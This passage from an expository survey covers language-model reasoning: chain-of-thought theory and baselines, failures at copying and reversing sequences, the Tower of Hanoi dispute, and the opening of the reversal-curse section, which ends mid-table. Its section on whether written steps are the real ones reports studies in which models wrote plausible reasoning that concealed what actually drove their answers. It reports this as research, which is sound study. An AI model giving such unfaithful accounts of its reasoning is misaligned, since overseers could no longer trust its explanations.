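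Without written steps, the network has to do all five lookups inside its layers, and it can't look inside box 1 until it has found out that box 4 leads there. It can use fewer rounds by combining moves. In one round, it can work out where two moves lead from every box at once (for example, from box 4 to box 5, and from box 5 to box 8). In the next round, it joins these to get four moves, from box 4 to box 8. One more lookup leads to box 6. This takes three rounds instead of five, and 1,000 moves would take about ten. But longer chains still need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

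Theorists have made the argument precise with circuits of threshold gates, like those in Malach's proof. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that these circuits can closely approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such a transformer cannot directly tell whether a path connects two points in an arbitrary graph. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

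Three papers established what written steps add:

- Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, considered arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. Under a standard assumption, a transformer of fixed depth can answer these directly only if its size grows faster than any power of the problem's length. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the steps in ordinary mathematical notation.
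- Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many steps are enough. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add very little. If it can grow as a fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates.

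The last result resembles Malach's proof, in which each token records the output of one gate. But Malach's theorem is about learning from suitable data, while these three results show only that suitable weights exist. None of them implies that training on web text will find those weights.

The theorems also have limited power to explain the 2022 failures. They concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas four coin flips have only 16 possible patterns, and a model with billions of parameters could store the answers. The coin-flip task is the parity problem with flips in place of 1s. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a proof that transformers cannot compute parity if their attention picks out single tokens. Threshold circuits can compute it, however, because they can count. Whether transformers can compute parity in theory therefore depends on how the theorist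 simplifies the network, and GPT-3 probably failed on four flips more because of what it had learned than because of what its layers could do.

Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the gains by changing the prompts for the largest LaMDA:

| What the model wrote | GSM8K | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
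| The answer, then the working | 6.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| The working, then the answer | 14.3 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

The dots gave the model more tokens, and so more computation, but no intermediate results to use. Working written after the answer could help the model retrieve the right knowledge but could not affect the answer. Only working written before the answer helped, as one would expect if the improvement comes from the written intermediate results.

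### The baseline problem: the study of November 2026

Measuring what chain-of-thought prompting adds requires knowing how well a model does without it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons included nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. This mattered little for GPT-3, but newer models often write out their working unasked, and sometimes even when the prompt forbids it. When the researchers asked one Alibaba model to divide 10 by ⅔ and give only the answer, it began by explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal.

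Ariel and colleagues compared three conditions. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt included "Let's think step by step". In the requested baseline, the researchers asked for the final answer without any working. In the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and limited the model to 16 tokens. The main panel was 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The models answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The researchers averaged over 24 prompt templates so that the wording of one prompt would not decide the result.

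Requested answers were longer than 16 tokens on 43 percent of the questions in each mathematics benchmark and on 32 percent in BIG-Bench Hard. The share varied widely by model, from 0 to 100 percent on GSM8K. In mathematics, a separate judge model found at least one reasoning step in about two thirds of the long answers and in almost none of the short ones. On the MATH-500 questions that got long requested answers, those answers were right 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for forced answers and 46.9 percent for chain-of-thought answers.

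A short calculation shows how this shrinks the measured gain. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, the requested baseline has accuracy

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and the gain over it is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

A model that always reasons when asked for a direct answer (w = 1) appears to gain nothing from chain-of-thought prompting, even if it depends heavily on written steps.

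The most accurate model in the study, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba called Qwen4-Max, came close to this. On 398 MATH-500 questions, with its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. Under the requested baseline, it had already given long answers to 79 percent of the questions. The remaining 21 percent would account for a gain of about 3.4 points (21 percent of 16.0), close to the 2.7 measured.

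For about one pair of models in five, the choice of baseline also reversed which of the two gained more. It affected the 2022 claim that larger models gain more, which the researchers checked in eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. The table shows in how many series the gain rose with size:

| Benchmark | Against requested answers | Against forced answers |
|---|---|---|
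| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The results do not consistently support the claim under either baseline. When Ariel and colleagues compared models by accuracy instead of size, stronger models gained more from chain-of-thought over forced answers on all three benchmarks. On MATH-500, each extra point of baseline accuracy was associated with about one extra point of gain over forced answers, but almost no extra gain over requested answers. The older claim that chain-of-thought harms the smallest models held in at most three of the eight series on any benchmark.

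Forcing an answer also has problems. One of the Qwen models got 36.2 percent of MATH-500 right when asked for the answer and 50.7 percent when the researchers wrote the start of its reply, though it rarely showed any working in either case. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning and that each suits a different purpose. A company that will ask its model for short answers should measure it that way. The forced baseline better measures what a single pass through the network can compute, because it leaves no room for written reasoning. Every model tested was instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show how much base models of the same size would gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

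### Gains in mathematics and symbolic tasks

Sprague and colleagues argued in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025) that written steps help most when a problem needs a chain of exact operations. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, they found that written steps made little difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. The claim held when Ariel and colleagues tested it against both baselines. On BIG-Bench Hard, algorithmic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when measured against requested answers and 18.2 points more when measured against forced answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain was only 0.7 points.

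This pattern fits the serial account, since finding two facts in a passage takes few dependent steps and a single pass is often enough. On some tasks, chain-of-thought lowers accuracy. Ariel and colleagues list a 2025 paper that found this with artificial grammars, and the drop was larger for stronger models. In these tasks, people or models judge whether strings fit a pattern they have picked up from examples.

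Written steps also don't guarantee that a model can handle harder problems than it has learned from. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024), in *Assessing the Emergent Symbolic Reasoning Abilities of Llama Large Language Models*, tested the 2023 Llama 2 models on nested formulas such as (12 + (3 − (4 + 5))). These can be solved by repeatedly replacing an innermost bracket with its value: 4 + 5 = 9, then 3 − 9 = −6, then 12 − 6 = 6. The models wrote out their steps without being asked, but larger models did better than smaller ones mostly on formulas with one or two levels of nesting. On arithmetic with four levels, performance barely improved from 7 to 70 billion parameters, even in versions with extra training in mathematics.

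Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues go further in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), arguing that models imitate the form of reasoning they have seen. They trained small networks from scratch on letter-manipulation puzzles with written steps, and accuracy collapsed when the task, length or format differed from the training data. One reply is that training tiny networks on a narrow set of puzzles puts little pressure on them to learn anything general. Li and Webb's transformers, for example, learned the ABA and ABB patterns with a larger vocabulary but failed with a small one. Zhao's experiment shows that next-token training on written steps can produce a brittle imitation, but it can't show that training on trillions of varied tokens must do so.

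### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the computation that led to the answer. Correct working followed by a correct answer does not establish this. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that had reached the right answer and found nearly all of them sound. One exception asked how many of 36 penguins remain after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA worked out that each group had 12 penguins and then answered 12, without subtracting the two groups from 36. The answer was right because all three groups are the same size. Wei and colleagues expected such accidents to be much more common on multiple-choice questions, which have few possible answers.

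Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, provided more direct evidence that a model's written steps can justify an answer that had another cause. They nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers, for example by arranging the solved examples so that the correct option was always (A). Accuracy on 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options and almost never mentioned the nudge.

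Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the chain varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks the answers of larger and more capable models depended on it less.

On the 100 MATH-500 questions also given to the panel, Qwen4-Max was right 98.9 percent of the time with chain-of-thought and 83.9 percent of the time when forced to answer at once, so it could usually reach the right answer without writing any steps. Some of these answers may come from memory, because the questions have been public for years. Whether the model recalls the answer or works it out, the steps it writes for such problems need not be the ones that produce the answer.

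Written reasoning is most likely to be faithful when a problem is too long for the model to solve in one pass. In the last-letter test, code-davinci-002 never got a list right when it had to answer at once, but got most right with least-to-most prompting, so the written strings must have carried the result from one step to the next. Even then, a model might leave out a consideration that influenced its answer, as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 have done.

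### Does the prompt supply the reasoning or elicit it?

If a prompt contains the whole procedure, a correct answer may show only that the model can follow instructions. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues interpret many successes this way, and the 2022 papers give this view some support. Wei and colleagues call their symbolic tests "toy tasks" because the examples already provide the complete structure of the solution. Zhou and colleagues gave the model even more help. Their prompts also showed how to divide the problem, and the researchers passed each part to the model in turn.

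Copying a procedure onto new items is still an ability that models have to acquire in training. Given the same examples, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM got 18 percent of two-word names right, while the largest version got 99 percent. The content of the examples can also matter less than expected. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Boshi Wang and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with invalid reasoning and still got 80 to 90 percent of the performance that valid examples produced.

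"Let's think step by step" is the best evidence for the view that the prompt elicits reasoning, because it doesn't tell the model how to solve the problem. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 sentences on MultiArith, where the model got 17.7 percent right with no added sentence. "Let's think step by step" raised that to 78.7 percent and "Let's think about this logically" to 74.5, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8 and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5. A sentence helped if it made a worked solution the natural continuation, and the model supplied the method. Worked examples from a different subject, a commonsense quiz, helped less than the bare sentence, giving 27.0 percent.

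By 2026 many models reasoned in writing without being prompted to, as the requested baseline shows. This is evidence against the idea that prompts supply the reasoning, but it doesn't show that prediction alone produced this behavior. Petruzzellis and colleagues had already noticed that adding "step by step" did nothing for Llama 2 Chat, which wrote out its steps anyway, and they attributed this to its training with human feedback. The older result from PaLM is still better evidence on this point, because PaLM is a base model and it solved far more problems after one sentence was added to the prompt.

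Base models often lacked a way to choose the right steps for an unfamiliar task. Wei and colleagues tried to write a chain-of-thought prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed despite their best attempts, but a third wrote out the steps in a way that let the same model solve the task perfectly. The model could carry out every step in that prompt, but a person had to work out what the steps should be.

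## Reversing and copying sequences

In 2020 OpenAI gave GPT-3 10,000 common English words spelled backwards and asked for each one spelled forwards, with solved examples in the prompt. The largest version got 44 right, or 0.44 percent. It recovered 67 percent of the words in a similar test that put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of each word.

Reversing and copying sequences are clean tests because their rules are simple. For an input x of length n, the output y is given by y_k = x_(n+1−k) for reversal and y_k = x_k for copying. Neither task needs knowledge of the world, and a program can check the answer exactly. The items can be anything, so a tester can easily produce strings that no training text contains. If each item is a single token, one string is harder than another only because it is longer or more repetitive. A person may lose their place while copying a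 thousand zeros and ones, but anyone who can copy ten already knows how to copy a thousand. The reversal curse is a separate problem that concerns relations, not the order of a string.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

Part of GPT-3's trouble came from tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens. A common word such as *wheat* may be a single token, which the network receives as one list of numbers rather than five letters. *Taehw* is not a word, so tokenization splits it into several fragments unrelated to the token for *wheat*. To convert one into the other, a model has to know how its tokens are spelled. The inserted punctuation probably made the other test easier by putting most letters in their own tokens.

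*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that a token's initial representation doesn't contain all its letters, especially those after the first. The network reconstructs the rest in its middle and later layers. *CharBench* (2025) tested models on counting the letters in words and naming the letter at a given position. Accuracy averaged 50.3 percent and fell as the tokens got longer.

But tokenization doesn't explain the whole failure. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) compared two models with 816 million parameters, one of which also received information about each token's letters. Neither model reversed any of 100 words correctly, and both consistently wrote the word forwards instead. The models were small and the test had only 100 words, but the result suggests that access to the letters is not enough.

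Reversing a word takes three steps:

| Step | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spell the word out | w h e a t | knowing the letters in the token |
| Reverse the letters | t a e h w | applying the rule |
| Join them | taehw | writing unfamiliar fragments |

A model that answers immediately has to combine all three steps. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, models do the first step accurately, but this accuracy doesn't extend to spelling words backwards. Lists of single-token items remove the first and third steps, so they test the rule more directly than words do.

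### Reversing lists with written steps

Researchers have trained small transformers to reverse lists perfectly, so the architecture doesn't rule the task out. In 2022, a large model could reverse five items only if a person wrote suitable steps into the prompt. By 2025, reasoning models wrote their own steps, and researchers could test how accuracy changed on much longer lists.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on, to reverse lists of varying lengths. The models reversed short lists almost perfectly but became less accurate as the lists grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate than the other two. Raju and Netrapalli didn't test the models with reasoning off, so their results don't show how much the written steps contributed.

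They attribute the errors to noise in attention. At each step of a reversal, the network should attend to one item and ignore the others, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. These small errors add up over a longer list, and the model writes a wrong token when their sum crosses a threshold. If the sum grows in proportion to the list's length c and follows a bell curve, accuracy depends on only two numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 their formula reduces to

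accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

The table uses an invented noise rate of r = 0.0001. For comparison, the last column assumes that each token has the same independent chance of error, set so that the two columns agree at 100 items:

| Items in the list | Accumulating noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

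If noise accumulates, accuracy stays near perfect and then drops quickly as sequences get longer, even though the network does the same thing at every length. A formula based on this noise fitted most of the eight tasks, while one that assumed independent errors fitted the data poorly.

But a good fit does not prove the cause. Raju and Netrapalli got equally good fits when they assumed the total error grows more slowly, with the square root of the length. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked again when the prompt prescribed one method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it wasn't applying a single rule, even if each method was a good one.

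They also reduced the errors in multiplication with a prompt that had the model rewrite each number as a polynomial. For example, 352 becomes 3x² + 5x + 2, so every digit carries a label for its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This suggests that part of the model's difficulty is finding the right digit.

### Copying in mid-2026

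Copying involves no reordering, so it should be easier than reversal. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested it in June 2026 on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They used three kinds of input:

- **Unbalanced strings** consisted of the letters *a* and *b*, with *a* making up about 95 percent.
- **Recursive strings** started from one symbol, and each round wrote the string so far, a random symbol, and the string so far again. Starting from 0 and adding 1, 1 and 0 gives 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010.
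- **Lists of measurements** came from simulated experiments such as a swinging pendulum, and the model had to rewrite them as a Python list without changing any number.

The first two kinds had 128 to 4,095 symbols, each chosen to be a single token for the model being tested. The third had 200 to 500 numbers. All fit easily within the models' input length limits. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right.

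Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 percent. Exact-match scoring accounts for part of this drop.

Wen and colleagues switched off reasoning before answering for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, but they don't give a setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude. The results therefore mostly show how well models copy straight from the prompt, and a model that first numbered the symbols might do better.

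Another experiment showed that repetition, as well as length, made strings harder to copy. The researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 random letters to make strings of 1,000 letters, then changed each letter with some probability. With blocks of four, a 2 percent chance of change leaves 92 percent of the blocks intact, while a 25 percent chance leaves 32 percent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied the strings less accurately when more of the blocks were intact.

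### Matching context instead of position

Wen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to copy. A network can copy by position, so that the fifth output token is the fifth input token. It can also copy by context, finding its last few output tokens in the input and copying whatever came next, as induction heads do.

Context works well for ordinary prose, where a run of several words rarely occurs twice. Suppose the input is 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 and the network matches the last three tokens it has written:

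| Copied so far | Last three tokens | Where they occur in the input | What follows them there | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | positions 2–4 and 4–6 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | positions 2–4 and 4–6 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The context is the same in both rows, but the right answer differs, so any method that considers only these three tokens must get at least one row wrong. Matching four tokens doesn't help, because 0 1 0 1 also occurs twice. Matching five tokens does, but a string that repeats for hundreds of tokens would require a match hundreds of tokens long.

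A network that copies by position doesn't have this problem, but it has to work out how far back to look. If a three-token separator follows an input of n tokens, each output token lies n + 3 places after its source. The distance is 10 for the string above and 103 for a string of 100 tokens. Most language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. "Ten tokens back" is therefore easy to learn, but "n + 3 tokens back" requires finding n first.

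Wen and colleagues proved that no single-layer transformer with this type of encoding can copy every binary string of up to five tokens. Two layers are enough for strings up to a length that depends on the size of the weights. Larger models could therefore copy by position, but training doesn't seem to lead them to use position alone.

Wen and colleagues examined this in small transformers trained only to copy strings of up to 100 tokens. When the training strings were random, with equal chances of 0 and 1, the networks copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on other kinds, probably because they had learned to match context. Networks trained on unbalanced strings scored nearly perfectly on every kind of string up to the trained length, but not on longer ones. In one network, some attention went to the markers around the string, as copying by position would require, and some went to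 matching context, so the researchers conclude that it mixes the two methods. They think large models do the same, though they looked inside only small ones.

### Arranging text on a grid

If the input and the copy are on separate lines, the source of each token is directly above it:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
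| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | | |

Wen and colleagues turned this idea into a position encoding called 2D-RoPE. Each token gets a row number and a column number. At every line break, the row number goes up and the column number resets to zero. Half of the encoding represents distance in rows and the other half distance in columns. To copy a string of any length, the network attends to the token one row up in the same column, or a fixed number of columns away if a label precedes the output.

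They trained one-layer networks with this encoding to copy strings of 1 to 100 tokens. These networks copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the longest training length, and networks with 12 layers did so at up to 100 times that length. Networks with standard encodings failed on strings slightly longer than those in training.

Those networks did nothing but copy, so the researchers also pretrained ordinary language models on web text and then fine-tuned them on 200,000 examples of copying unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, got these percentages of strings entirely right:

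| Length in tokens | Unbalanced, RoPE | Unbalanced, 2D-RoPE | Recursive, RoPE | Recursive, 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 26.8 | 100 | 8.7 | 98.1 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 92.0 | 0 | 92.6 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 61.8 | 0 | 87.3 |

The models had never trained on recursive strings, so the first row tests them on a new kind of content. The 2D-RoPE model scored about the same as the other on common-sense questions, at 46.8 against 45.9 percent. Despite its advantage, it still got more than a third of the unbalanced strings wrong at 8,000 tokens.

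The method also depends on line breaks. When another symbol separated the input from the copy, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage, but a version that learns where rows begin kept the advantage.

The grid helps less with reversal because the source of output token k is in column n + 1 − k, so the number of columns between them changes at every step. On a single line, the source of the first output token is the nearest item in the list, and the distance to the source grows by two with each token after that. In *cat dog sun reversed is sun dog cat*, the distances are 3, 5 and 7. These distances don't depend on the length of the list, but the network has to keep track of how many items it has written.

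### Counting from the end of a list

To reverse a sequence, a model must find the k-th item from the end at step k. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested this skill on its own in *The Position Curse* (May 2026). With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27 percent of the time when asked for the second-to-last of the letters X, V, Z, Y. It also usually failed to give the second-to-last branch of a code snippet with only two branches.

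The failure isn't due to an inability to count, as results for two sizes of Qwen3.5 make clear. The percentages are for models that answered at once, after three solved examples:

| Question | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| How many items are in the list? | 78 | 100 |
| Which is the n-th of 20 items from the start? | 22.9 | 83.9 |
| Which is the n-th of 20 items from the end? | 5.8 | 16.1 |

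Guessing would score 5 percent on the last two questions. The larger model learned to count from the start but still scored close to chance when it counted from the end. Other model families also did worse backwards than forwards.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network labels each item with its position as it reads, so a forward question needs only a lookup. A backward question also needs a subtraction. To retrieve the third item from the end of a list of 20, the network has to find the length, calculate 20 − 3 + 1 = 18 and look up item 18. They speculate that RoPE makes the subtraction harder, because it affects where the network attends but does not write positions into the information that attention passes on.

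When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model, could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy across forward and backward questions rose from 63 to 94 percent, with almost all of the gain on the backward ones. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model had the necessary skills but couldn't combine them in one pass. Reasoning made little difference to the models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and sometimes lowered their scores. Even with reasoning, the larger models often made mistakes when counting backwards.

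Training on suitable examples also helped. The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They used about 70,000 questions about position and computed the loss only on the answers. On a separate test of Python list expressions, the model's accuracy rose from 32.2 to 70.8 percent, and from 17 to 71 percent on expressions that count from the end. A brief round of training on all the weights gave only 36.2 percent.

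### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Copying and reversing a sequence both require applying a short rule many times. In June 2025, Apple researchers set off a wide dispute about whether reasoning models reason with a paper that tested the same ability, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

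"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared the first two with versions that don't reason. Each model tried every puzzle size 25 times and had to list every move. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

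Three further results led Shojaee and colleagues to conclude that the models were not carrying out a general procedure:

- When the prompt contained the complete algorithm, the models failed at about the same size as before.
- The models wrote *fewer* reasoning tokens on puzzles near and beyond the size at which they failed, although they had plenty left.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It also failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

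Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, familiarity affected performance more than the number of moves did.

### The reply about output limits

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a paper written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. He argued that the tests measured how much the models could write. At about 10 tokens per move, the answers have these lengths:

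| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so they could not have written out the answer for 13 disks. Lawsen estimated that 100,000 tokens would be enough for 13 disks but not 14. He also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the first version of the Apple paper scored models as failing these puzzles. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

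Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Apple's revised paper drops the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. The output limit explains much less. Lawsen noted that most models failed before nine disks, far below the limit, and suggested that they chose to stop early. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and stopping early does not explain an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, found that no answer hit the limit, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

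Lawsen's program test shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could execute it. Producing it may not mean much, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with published solutions. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs because they don't test execution, though a model given the choice would sensibly write a program rather than list 32,767 moves.

### Hard steps in later puzzle tests

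Later work has mostly tried to explain why execution fails. Raju and Netrapalli asked models for the first c moves of a puzzle with 10 disks. They shuffled the disks' labels to make memorized answers useless and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. On move 6, for example, the second-smallest disk moves, because 6 is 110 in binary and its last 1 is second from the right. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, along a curve similar to the one for list reversal. They take this as evidence that small errors accumulate, rather than that reasoning breaks down at some threshold.

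The Apple result is still relevant to newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and reported the same sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi when the solution became too long for a model to track.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open models the full strategy. In one condition, they asked for a single move at a time, each in a fresh prompt that contained only the current position. This usually worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's chance of error was at most 8 percent on any move. Voting can correct such errors. If a model is wrong 8 percent of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

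Their other puzzle was Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting raises the error rate on these moves. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 65 percent of the time. These moves differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest ones in the puzzle.

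This is a problem for the view that the models have the rule and apply it with some noise. The written strategy covers all positions equally, so a system that followed it should not fail repeatedly at particular ones. The Tower of Hanoi results fit a noisy rule much better.

Pushkin and Abbé reduced the problem by having the model predict eight moves ahead and combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces per side in 76 percent of attempts, while voting on single moves had failed beyond 11 per side. GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 per side, which takes 323 moves, in 80 percent of attempts. A conventional program chose which prompts to send and counted the votes, so these scores measure the combined system.

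### Objective, data and architecture

The copying experiments separate the effect of the training objective from that of the architecture more clearly than most experiments do. The study's 730-million-parameter models, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text with different position encodings, reached almost the same loss on new text, 2.381 with RoPE and 2.388 with 2D-RoPE. After identical fine-tuning, the 2D-RoPE model copied 96.3 percent of unbalanced strings of 2,000 tokens, and the RoPE model copied 29.2 percent. Next-token loss on ordinary text therefore barely distinguished the encoding that suits long copies from the one that doesn't.

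Both models learned by next-token prediction, so the objective did not prevent the better one from generalizing. But it did not favor the general method either, because matching context and using position give the same answers on most training strings and therefore almost the same loss. The architecture then largely determines which method the network learns, and so how it performs on longer or more repetitive strings.

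More data of the same kind may not be enough to change this. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an already trained model with standard RoPE, on the copying task, and it still failed. Training did improve counting from the end of a list without any change to the architecture, so data was at least part of that problem. It is unclear whether the improvement would hold for much longer lists, because the researchers trained on lists of 10 to 50 items and tested on lists of up to 20.

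Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, compared architectures on the four Apple puzzles. They trained two small pretrained models, T5 and GPT-2, to predict the next position in a puzzle. On Blocks World, the block-stacking puzzle, T5 learned from puzzles with up to seven blocks and then solved 81 percent of those with eight to ten. GPT-2, which has twice as many parameters, solved none of the larger ones. T5 reads the current position and the goal in both directions before it writes anything, while GPT-2 reads only from left to right. Mannem and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than scale.

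Their evidence supports this only for small models and one puzzle. Neither model solved more than a few of the other three puzzles, and the dataset had only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, some of which they held out for testing. GPT-2's input also put the goal after the current position, so the network processed the position without information about the goal. Putting the goal first might have helped without changing the architecture.

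Whether prediction "alone" is enough for a model to learn to copy therefore depends on whether the position encoding counts as help. With the usual transformer, the 2026 models hadn't learned a copying rule that holds at any length, even after training on trillions of tokens. If the designer may choose the encoding, a one-layer network can learn such a rule from strings of no more than 100 tokens.

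## Relations learned in only one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. The model has to recall a fact from training when given the mother's name instead of the son's, whereas reversing a list requires rearranging items that are all in the prompt.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the problem for any relation R and its inverse R⁻¹. A model has the curse if it handles statements of the form a R b well but makes mistakes on b R⁻¹ a. If R is "has the mother", the two statements could be "Cruise has the mother Pfeiffer" and "Pfeiffer is the mother of Cruise". Both describe the same fact, so a system that applied the rule connecting R and R⁻¹ to everything it learned would do equally well on both.

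### The 2023 experiment

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities, so that no model could have met the facts before. One sentence read "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts gave the name first, thirty gave the description first, and thirty more appeared in both orders, so that the model could pick up that facts can be stated either way round. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked about the first two groups in new wording. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got these percentages right:

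| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
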